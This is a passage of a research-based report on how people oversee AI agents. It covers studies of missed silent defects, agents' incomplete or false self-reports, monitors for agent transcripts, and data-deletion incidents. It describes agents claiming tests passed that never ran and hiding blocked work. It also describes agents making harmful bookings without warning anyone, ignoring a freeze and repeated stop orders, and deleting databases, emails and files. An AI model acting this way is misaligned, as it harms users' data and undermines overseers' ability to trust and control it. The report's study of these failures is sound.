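The Magentic-UI study gave some evidence of the same problem with confidence, and a larger experiment supports it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct lines accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. Explanations in plain language did not help overall,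 and poor ones made people more confident.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. Asking oneself "Did I check this more carefully than usual?" is therefore probably better than asking "Am I sure?".

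Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching an agent's mistakes, perhaps because a silent defect gives its user no feedback to learn from.

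### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). This is consistent with automation complacency, since a single success may be enough to make people relax again.

The contrast rests on very little data. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and for them the silent defect was always the last task of a round. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), though it remained significant after the researchers accounted for differences in task difficulty. But one more success among the 11 would have doubled the rate to 18%. The published figures also disagree by one task. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people caught 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14, but the two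 groups add up to 13.

Across all the tasks, people caught about as many silent defects before a visible failure as after one. If a failure does make people more alert, the effect probably does not last long.

### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, the code had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have revealed it, because the balance would have been $50 instead of zero.

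Most people did make some effort. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt stopped, which accounts for all 43 misses:

| Where the attempt stopped | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
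| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the misses, the participant never tested for a specific way the code might be wrong. When participants did run such a test, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 tasks.

People did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, so the improvement in the second round came from better checks. One participant had noticed a failure in their first-round results and thought "there might be a trap in the questions". Everyday users of agents rarely get a report on the errors they missed, so the first-round rate of 28% may be more realistic. However, some participants said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

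### If one result in twenty is wrong

Suppose an agent returns 1,000 results and 50 of them (5%) have a silent defect. If users catch and fix 39% of these, or about 20, then about 30 remain, which is about 3% of all the results. In general, the share of results that stays wrong is *d*(1 − *c*), where *d* is the share with silent defects and *c* is the share of those that users catch and fix. At the beginners' catch rate, 4.2% of results would stay wrong, compared with 2.1% at the advanced programmers' rate.

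The 5% is an assumption, and the true rate will depend on the agent and the task. Even if only 3% of accepted results are wrong, someone who accepts 20 in a week has about a 46% chance of at least one undetected defect. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of developers, 99.1% of respondents said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only a quarter said they read every line before running it.

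By the same formula, if the agent improved until only 2.5% of its results had a silent defect, fewer errors would remain even if nobody checked anything. This is a reason not to worry too much about complacency, unless people respond by delegating much more work, or more dangerous work.

### When there is no code to read

Users of generated interfaces have fewer ways to check for errors than these programmers had. Someone with a generated savings calculator usually cannot read its code, has no automatic checks, and may not know the right formula. Giving them tests might not help much. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, point out that users then have to check whether the tests match what they wanted, and that unit tests, which check small pieces of code, can be a poor fit for non-technical users. The beginners' 16.7% may be a better guide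 to such users than the overall 39%, though even the beginners could read simple Python.

But many generated screens are also simpler than these tasks. A savings calculator may have only two or three controls, and its user can try dozens of values in a minute. Participants did best on the billing task, perhaps because people know what a refund should do to a balance. A person who knows their own bills might do as well without reading code. The $50 refund test needs no programming, and neither does setting a calculator's interest rate to zero. Thinking of the right test is harder, and most of the programmers failed to do it.

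An application could help with this by showing a worked example beside the tool, such as "$50 charged, $50 refunded, balance $0". The experiment does not show how much that would improve detection. Its short tasks with planted defects are very different from planning a retirement, so the 39% is best used as an example of how checking can fail.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at overseeing an agent the longer they do it.

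They add that the agents could learn from the decline. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval, and a tired user may approve any plan that reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and their evidence comes mainly from research on related problems such as flattery by chatbots.

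There is better evidence that relying on AI can stop people from acquiring skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers work with an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an overseer needs most. Scores in the AI group also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked for explanations or worked to understand the code averaged 65% or more, while those who relied on it more passively averaged less than 40%.

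*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect on solving fraction problems. In the better controlled of its two fraction experiments, people who had just had AI help solved 71% of the final problems alone, while people who had worked without it solved 77%. The loss was concentrated among people who had mainly asked the AI for answers. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, so the gap may reflect missed practice and lower motivation more than loss of an existing skill.

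It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel). In examinations without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain the drop.

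Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before that period and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work. This is only limited reassurance for users of agents, because most of them intend to keep using agents.

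The programming experiment supports only part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. It suggests that catching silent defects depends on skill, so developers who lose skill would probably miss more of them. But participants did better in the second round, and frequent users of agents did no worse than others. A session of six tasks is too short to show whether skills fade over months or years. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) covers a longer period. After six months, some developers said they had become less cautious, while others said they were spending more time checking the AI's work.

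### Matching the remedies to the failures

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- Adding friction, so that overseers have to think before they approve
- Choosing more carefully which decisions need a person
- Monitoring how well people oversee
- Training them, including regular practice without AI
- Scheduling breaks and rotating tasks
- Giving the job to people who have the expertise and do not benefit from approving

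They recommend using several together, and admit that users may dislike some of them and that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

Friction is the remedy that best fits the failures in the programming experiment. One version has people record their own view before they see the agent's. A participant who had written down "equal charge and refund, balance zero" before opening the billing code would have had the right test ready. A general reminder to be careful would probably help less, since most participants were already checking something.

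To monitor reviewers, an employer can plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether they catch them. If alertness fades after one correct result, employers would have to plant errors very often. But people in the experiment improved markedly after seeing their first-round results, so planted errors may be most useful when reviewers learn which ones they missed. The experiment also linked Python skill to catching errors, which supports regular practice without AI. Breaks would not have helped much in this experiment, because people who were making an effort ran the wrong test.

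Most of these measures require an employer to carry them out. Someone whose agent buys groceries has nobody to plant errors or arrange training, and depends on whatever friction the developer builds into the product.

### Checking only some results

Agents would save little time if users had to check all the agents' work, and few users want to. In a survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about subtle bugs that pass review, yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that many relied on test results, read the agent's plan instead of its work, or skimmed the work. The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary because agents produce more than anyone can review.

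A simple calculation supports checking selectively. Suppose a result has a silent defect with probability *d*, a closer check takes *t* minutes and leads to a fix with probability *q* if there is a defect, and a missed defect takes *L* minutes to put right. The check is worthwhile on average if *dqL* > *t*. With *d* at 5%, *q* at 65% (the 26 of 40 tasks above) and *t* at five minutes, *L* must exceed about 154 minutes. If only 1% of results have a silent defect, the threshold rises to almost 13 hours. As agents improve, it therefore makes sense to check fewer results, but still to spend five minutes checking any result where an error could cost someone their savings.

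The experiment also suggests that feeling unsure is a poor guide to what to check. Users who checked only when unsure would have missed most of the silent defects in this study, because people felt sure of the work that contained them. The harm an error could do and whether anyone can reverse it are better guides, and users often know both in advance. Checking a few ordinary results at random would also help. It keeps people in practice and gives them a rough idea of how often the agent is wrong, which they cannot learn only from errors that become obvious without checking.

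## What agents leave out when they report their work

People deciding which of an agent's results to check usually start with the agent's final message. That message can be entirely accurate and still omit a fact that would have made them look more closely.

### Three records of one task

An agent usually leaves three records of a task. Its plan describes what it intends to do. The action log lists what it did, such as each file it opened and each command it ran. Its self-report is the final message to the user. The model writes the plan and the self-report, while the surrounding software records each action in the log as it happens, so the log can be used to check the other two.

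*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) made this comparison for 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The logs contained 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command.

A language model split each self-report into separate claims. Simple rules then matched a claim to the log if it named a file or command, and a language model tried to place the rest. The researchers defined omission as the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

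omission = 1 − (actions that a claim matches ÷ all actions in the log)

Suppose an agent has to fix a date bug on a hotel's booking website. Its log has 22 actions: it reads nine files, searches the code five times, edits three files, runs the tests four times and runs one command on the bookings database. It then reports, "I fixed the date bug in the booking form, and all tests pass." This report covers only two of the actions, one edit and the last test run. It leaves out the other 20, so omission is 1 − 2/22, or about 0.91.

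Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 real sessions with both a log and a usable report, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

The method of counting explains much of the one-in-eleven figure. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims about 59 actions leave at least 93% of the log unmatched, however well the agent chose them. This exaggerates omission, because a sentence such as "I updated the date format in all twelve templates" counts as a mention of only one edit. The model that matched the difficult claims to actions did so too readily, which understates omission. The figure is therefore good evidence that reports are highly condensed, but not a precise measure of how much they cover.

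### What a reader could reconstruct

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each self-report on its own and asked it to list the actions behind it, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list against the log with F1, a measure that penalises both missing and invented items:

F1 = 2 × correct items ÷ (items listed + items in the log)

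The average score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that someone who has only the report can recover about a fifth of the log.

The hotel's report would score no better. A reader could correctly infer one edit and one test run from it, which gives a score of 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 22), or about 0.17, even if the agent had nothing to hide. The researchers also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, whereas a developer would correctly guess that the agent had read some files before editing them. People would probably recover more of the log than the model did, but mostly the least important parts.

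Omissions were also a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

### Reports that resemble an abandoned plan

Agents often depart from their plans, sometimes for good reasons. In the sessions with a recorded plan, they abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. To see whether the reports reflected such changes, the researchers compared the sequence of action types in each report with the sequences in the plan and the log:

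drift = (share of the report that fits the plan) − (share of the report that fits the log)

Suppose an agent planned to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but did only the first two. If it reports editing the file and running the tests, both reported actions match the plan but only the edit matches the log, so drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The median drift was exactly zero in the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift increased as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of about 0.55. After the largest departures, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work.

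Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so drift cannot be positive. When an agent abandons its plan, drift can be positive but doesn't have to be, so the result for those sessions is more informative. That result still rests on six broad categories and reports of about four claims, and it does not show that the agents meant to mislead. If a report sounds just like the plan a user approved, the resemblance does not prove that the agent followed the plan.

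### Claims that the log does not support

An agent's report can also describe things that never happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure this with a "commission rate", the share of claims that the log does not support. Their software, which used a language model to judge the claims, calculated a rate of 35.3%. They checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with only 55. The model had judged 67% of these claims to be supported, compared with 36% in the human check. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers published the rate but drew no conclusions from it.

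They were right to drop the check, which was far too generous to the agents. Its failure is also a warning to anyone who plans to have one model verify another's report. The 99 claims came only from those that the simple rules could not match, which were presumably harder to verify, so the 64% figure does not give the share of all claims that were false.

In the check, one agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but its log contained no upload. Almost a third of the claims in all the reports concerned outcomes like these, which users most want to know but often cannot confirm directly from a log.

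### Which omissions matter

There is good reason to keep reports short, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log and few people would read it. Participants in the Magentic-UI study found the full trace long and repetitive. The hotel's owner does not need to know about the nine files the agent read, so a high omission score may simply mean that the agent wrote a good summary.

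But the score would be the same if one of the unmentioned edits had switched off a failing test and the database command had changed the dates of 40 existing bookings. The owner would want to know about both, yet mentioning them in one more sentence would lower omission only from 0.91 to 0.82. The score is therefore a poor guide to a report's quality.

In the coding sessions, 1,148 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is 0.3% of all actions, or about one for every five sessions, so agents could mention every one without making their reports noticeably longer. The study does not measure how often agents reported these actions, which would have been more useful to know than how often they occurred.

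### Harm that agents did not mention

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing agents that use a computer as a person would. The tasks are ordinary office requests with a conflict spread over two screens. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. Another page records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and that her midwife advised against water above 38 °C. The agent has to combine the two pages to find the problem.

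The researchers used server logs to determine whether the agent made the harmful booking, and checked its messages for a warning. They give the fullest breakdown for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a separate build of that model, called 1017:

| How harmful tasks ended | DeepSeek, no reasoning | DeepSeek, high reasoning | 1017 build, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm and told the user nothing | 76.7% | 50.3% | 14.5% |
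| Did the harm and told the user | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Stopped and asked | 15.3% | 32.2% | 52.3% |
| Chose a safe alternative | 5.1% | 6.5% | 9.2% |

When these agents did the harm, they failed to mention it at least 95% of the time. This percentage covers only harmful runs, so it leaves out most runs in which an agent takes a conflict seriously, because the agent usually stops and the run isn't counted as harmful. The 1017 build stopped and asked more than three times as often as it caused harm without mentioning it.

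Agents also cannot report a danger they have not noticed. Without reasoning, DeepSeek almost never mentioned the relevant fact before it made a harmful booking. With reasoning, the 1017 build had written down the conflict in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs. One agent noted in its reasoning that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and called this "a potential safety issue", but it confirmed the scan and reported success without passing the warning on to its user.

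The result also depends on what counts as telling the user. Zhou and colleagues applied two definitions to eight configurations of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. When the agent had to name a risk, it failed to tell the user in 83% to 100% of harmful runs, depending on the configuration. When any mention of the person's condition was enough, the range was still 61% to 91%.

Claude and GPT models did much better. None of the five Claude and GPT configurations tested caused the harm in more than 3.6% of runs, though three left at least a third of the harmless versions of the tasks undone. Claude Opus 5.5 named the risk and stopped in 90.3% of the harmful tasks. The tasks were invented, so the table does not estimate how often agents conceal harm in daily use, but it does show that some current agents leave out the kind of fact that a short report should contain.

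### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 did not mention

OpenAI found a different omission in its own models in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

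Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's household spending, but the December bank statement is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven months and reports the total without mentioning the gap. This is a silent defect because the total looks normal, and the user may base next year's budget on that total. The agent could have prevented the problem with one sentence about the missing statement.

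Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Adding instructions takes little effort and doesn't require retraining the model, but a company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 would presumably have to add similar ones itself.

SEAM gives a reason not to rely on instructions alone, although it tested a different kind of instruction. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screens for anything unsafe before each action, harmful bookings fell from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with reasoning. This short addition to the prompt helped a lot, but most of the harmful bookings still happened.

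### Linking decisions to evidence

A second model, called a monitor, can also look for what the agent left out. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a way of preparing the record for such a monitor.

A program that doesn't use a language model builds the graph. It first splits the record into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph of the agent's messages is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result. The program stores each piece with its original text, an identifier and its position in the record.

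The program then uses explicit links, such as the identifier that connects a tool call to its result, to group the pieces into "behaviours". Each behaviour combines a user request, what the agent did about it, and what the agent told the user. Finally, the program arranges the behaviours by task and notes which tasks follow or refer to one another. For finished code, which may come without a conversation, it uses a similar method to group each result with the conditions and operations that produce it.

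In the hotel example, the program could place the request to fix the bug next to the edit that switched off a test, the later test run and the sentence "all tests pass". These might be far apart in the original record. The monitor reads the arranged version and describes a decision, its effect and what the user should confirm. Here it might write that the agent switched off a failing test, so the passing tests do not show that the bug is gone, and that the owner's developer should decide whether the test stays off. It must also cite one or two pieces of evidence so the developer can check the edit.

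The program copies evidence instead of summarising it, so the graph can only contain actions that are in the record. The Magentic-UI interface was weaker in this respect because its green ticks came from the agent's own reasoning. Even with the graph, the monitor still has to identify which decisions matter, and it often does this badly.

### What monitors find and miss

To measure this, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three parts of 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a program's specification, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the specification no longer covers. In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program, none of which its existing tests detect. For example, a changed program might award marks for answers that are only similar to the right one. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions from the collection that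 Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. Each recording ends just before the user objected to something, and the monitor has to identify the decision that prompted the objection.

Eight models served as monitors, with and without the graph. Averaging their published scores, which run from 0 to 1, gives these results:

| Task for the monitor | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the code for a missing requirement (SpecGAP) | 0.39 | 0.48 |
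| Locate the changed code (SilentSwap) | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Cite at least one right piece of evidence (FeedbackTrace) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Identify the decision to verify (FeedbackTrace) | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The graph helped most with finding code. The gains were about five points in the real sessions, which are closest to what a user would want from a monitor.

Sun and colleagues then examined the failures of three of the monitors. Even with the graph, these monitors failed to identify or fully describe 55 to 66 of the 100 decisions in the real sessions, depending on the monitor and on which of two models scored the answers. In every failure, the monitor had the relevant evidence but did not identify why it mattered, so finding more evidence would not have helped. The monitors ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning, as the agents in SEAM did.

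The test was easier than real use in one respect, because every session contained a decision to find and the monitors had that information. The researchers therefore ran another test in which half of the sessions contained no decision worth raising. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without one. GPT-5.6 Luna, an older OpenAI model, flagged 94% and 84%, so its alerts gave very little indication of whether a session contained one.

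If 50 of 1,000 sessions contained a decision that the user should check, GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag 27 of them, along with 152 sessions that need no attention, so about 15% of its alerts would be useful. Without the graph, its detection rate was 46% and its false alarm rate was 36%, so only 23 of its 365 alerts, or about 6%, would be useful. The graph more than doubles the share of useful alerts, but most alerts would still be unnecessary.

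Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review process for Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one task, Codex without the review reported that it had passed a test of its connection to an outside service. With the review, Codex found that the reply had come from a stored copy and reported that the live connection was still untested. In another task, Codex with the review found that 8 of 80 extra training examples came from the evaluation data, and it rejected the apparent improvement.

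Codex raised the important issue in all five tasks when the review was on. But the review also included automatic reminders and lists of questions to ask, so the graph may explain only part of this result. Because the researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without it, these cases are useful illustrations but weak evidence of how often the review would work.

### What a useful account would contain

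The people who labelled AgentMonBench's real sessions had a rule for what an agent must disclose, and it would suit self-reports too. A decision qualifies if it breaks an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task or of the evidence, risks substantial rework or a wrong attribution, or would probably have changed the user's choice. By this rule, the hotel's agent can leave out the files it read but must mention the test it switched off. A useful account of its 22 actions could still be very short:

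| What to include | Example |
|---|---|
| Consequential choices | "I switched off one failing test, which covers stays that run past the end of a month." |
| Failures | "I couldn't open last year's bookings, so I didn't check them." |
| Assumptions | "I read 03/04 as 3 April." |
| Links to the log | "The other 31 tests passed (action 22)." |
| What can be undone | "You can reverse the code edits. I also changed the dates of 40 bookings, and there is no backup." |

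A log can show that a file failed to open, but it may not show that the agent read 03/04 as a date in April rather than March, so the agent has to report such assumptions itself. The agent that guessed the aquarium's youth price should also have listed that guess. Because readers depend on the agent for this information, developers should test whether their agents disclose assumptions and failures, as OpenAI tested whether its agents disclosed obstacles.

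Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface link each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and mark any claim that no action verified. This would have put a warning on "All tests pass" in the session where no test had run. They also suggest showing which planned steps have no matching action, which would help users when a report resembles a plan the agent abandoned. The software running the agent should make these links where it can, because an agent that mistakenly reports running the tests may also cite the wrong action as proof.

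Software is also better able than the agent to list which actions can be undone. It can recognise deletions, payments and sent messages in the log, and check whether a backup exists. The list should include deadlines, because a hotel booking with free cancellation until 6 pm can be undone without charge only if the user reads the report before then.

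## Two incidents in which an agent deleted its user's data

In July 2025, a coding agent emptied the software investor Jason Lemkin's database and then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. In February 2026, an email agent deleted messages belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it not to act without her approval. Both users posted their conversations with the agents, so these cases are unusually well documented, but most of the details come from the users.

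### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a website where people build software by describing what they want to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business software companies, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had spent more than 100 hours on the app. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan.

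TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on 17 July, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had been using invented data and false test results to hide faults. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his explicit permission.

On 18 July, the agent told Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and that something must have happened since his last login. When he asked whether it had deleted the data, it said yes. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reports that the agent had replaced the existing tables with empty ones, which removed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

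*AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes posts in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had reported its tests as passed and that he caught the problem only when a batch job failed. He later had the agent write an apology to Replit's staff and complained that the first version left out the worst facts.

The agent's first message played down the damage, but the agent then exaggerated it by telling Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. On 19 July he posted that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. He may well have used Replit's restore function, in which case both accounts are partly right.

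The agent's statement that it had "panicked instead of thinking", which many headlines repeated, is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake without any record of the cause. SaaStr's own, more useful explanation is that the app under construction and the live app shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so every experiment put the real records at risk. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent gave bad advice about recovery because it lacked access to the company's internal documentation.

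SaaStr also says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register links the eleven warnings to a different problem, a set of 4,000 invented people. The number of warnings about the freeze is therefore uncertain, but the agent acknowledged the freeze instruction in its messages.

The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It said that he never published his full prompts, that "production" was a grand word for a quickly built project, and that Replit's introductory documentation already described the rollback, including for databases. The first two points are fair, and the third would be fair to an experienced programmer. But Replit advertised its service to people who could not code, who would naturally ask the agent whether recovery was possible.

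Lemkin lost time and spent about a day believing, or at least fearing, that the agent had ruined his work. Masad promised him a refund, and Replit's staff worked through the weekend on changes.

### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything. According to SaaStr, Replit also improved its restore function and gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the database separation as a beta release, so it did not immediately protect every app.

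On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent broke his again seconds later. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would solve this, since it protects the project only while the user stays in that mode.

The database change was a much stronger safeguard. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the live data but cannot alter the live database. The command that emptied Lemkin's tables would now empty only the test version.

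Some risk remains when a user publishes a new version of an app, because Replit then applies the agent's changes to the structure of the test database, such as a deleted column, to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a table and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the table's data. The user is relying on an approval prompt, which has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. Replit also warns in its documentation that some older apps may still use one database for both testing and live data.

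### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts quoted by Willison (2026).

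Yue believes that the agent lost this instruction during compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software compacts the earlier text into a shorter version, which can omit details. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and each email takes up 400. A test inbox of 100 emails would use 40,000 tokens and fit, but 5,000 emails would need two million, ten times the window's capacity. If the shorter version keeps "clean up the inbox" but omits "wait for approval", the remaining text contains no instruction to ask.

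This explanation is plausible, and it would also explain why the earlier test succeeded. A test on an inbox too small to cause compaction cannot show what happens after compaction, however long it runs. In Goldman (2026), *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Yue calls the episode a "rookie mistake". That is rather harsh, because trying the agent on unimportant email first was sensible, though the test needed a disposable copy of an inbox as large as the real one.

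Unlike Lemkin, Yue could see the deletion as it happened, because the agent's commands appeared in the chat on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, the last time in capital letters. The agent carried on, and a note in one of its commands described the plan as "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes.

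Compaction does not obviously explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, because Yue sent them while it was already deleting data. OpenClaw may have held new messages until the current run ended, but that is a guess. Ending the process stops the agent regardless, whereas a stop order sent in chat works only if the agent reads and obeys it.

Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged breaking the instruction and apologised. Goldman writes that Yue lost her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says she lost hundreds of emails. The lower figure fits better with a command that spared recent messages and those on the list.

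It is unclear whether Yue got her emails back. If the agent moved them to Gmail's bin, as the word "trash" suggests, they would normally have stayed there for 30 days. She would have had to restore them herself, since she was running open-source software on her own machine, with no company like Replit to offer a refund.

### Instructions, permissions and backups

The safeguards in the two cases differ mainly in whether they rely on the agent to do as it is told:

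| Safeguard | Lemkin and Replit | Yue and OpenClaw | Relies on the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask first | Agent broke it | Agent apparently lost it | Yes |
| Order to stop | Too late, since he found out afterwards | No effect in three attempts | Yes |
| Ending the program | Too late | Worked, after many deletions | No |
| No permission to delete | Not in place until later | Not in place | No |
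| Backup or bin | Restored the data | May have held the messages | No, if the agent cannot reach it |

An instruction has to work every time the agent acts. If an agent obeys "ask before deleting" in 99.9% of the actions where the rule matters, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 1,000 such actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that the failures are independent, which is too simple. If compaction removes the rule, the agent takes every later action without it, so one failure can lead to hundreds of deletions.

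A permission can prevent this without restricting the task much. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent can make just by reading email. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot her instruction. Muse's email settings already offer a similar choice. Lemkin's freeze could have worked the same way if Replit had let him switch the agent's database access to read-only.

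However, permissions are less precise than words. Few email programs could enforce "delete old newsletters, but nothing from my lawyer", so a user who wants the agent to delete newsletters may have to let it delete other emails too. Limits also slow the work down, and Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let Claude Code act without asking partly to save time. Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026) reports that when OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that Codex had deleted users' files, the company said this happened most often when people had given the agent control of their computer without protections enabled.

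Separating test data from real data also helps only if the separation is complete. In September 2026, a user told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project, but it deleted about 48,000 real files. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the agent misread where the test copy ended because of a Windows directory junction, a folder that leads to a different location.

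That deletion took 103 seconds, or roughly 470 files a second. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Yue had at least three minutes to intervene and still lost many messages. A stop button is useful, but it cannot protect data that an agent can delete before anyone reads its first message.

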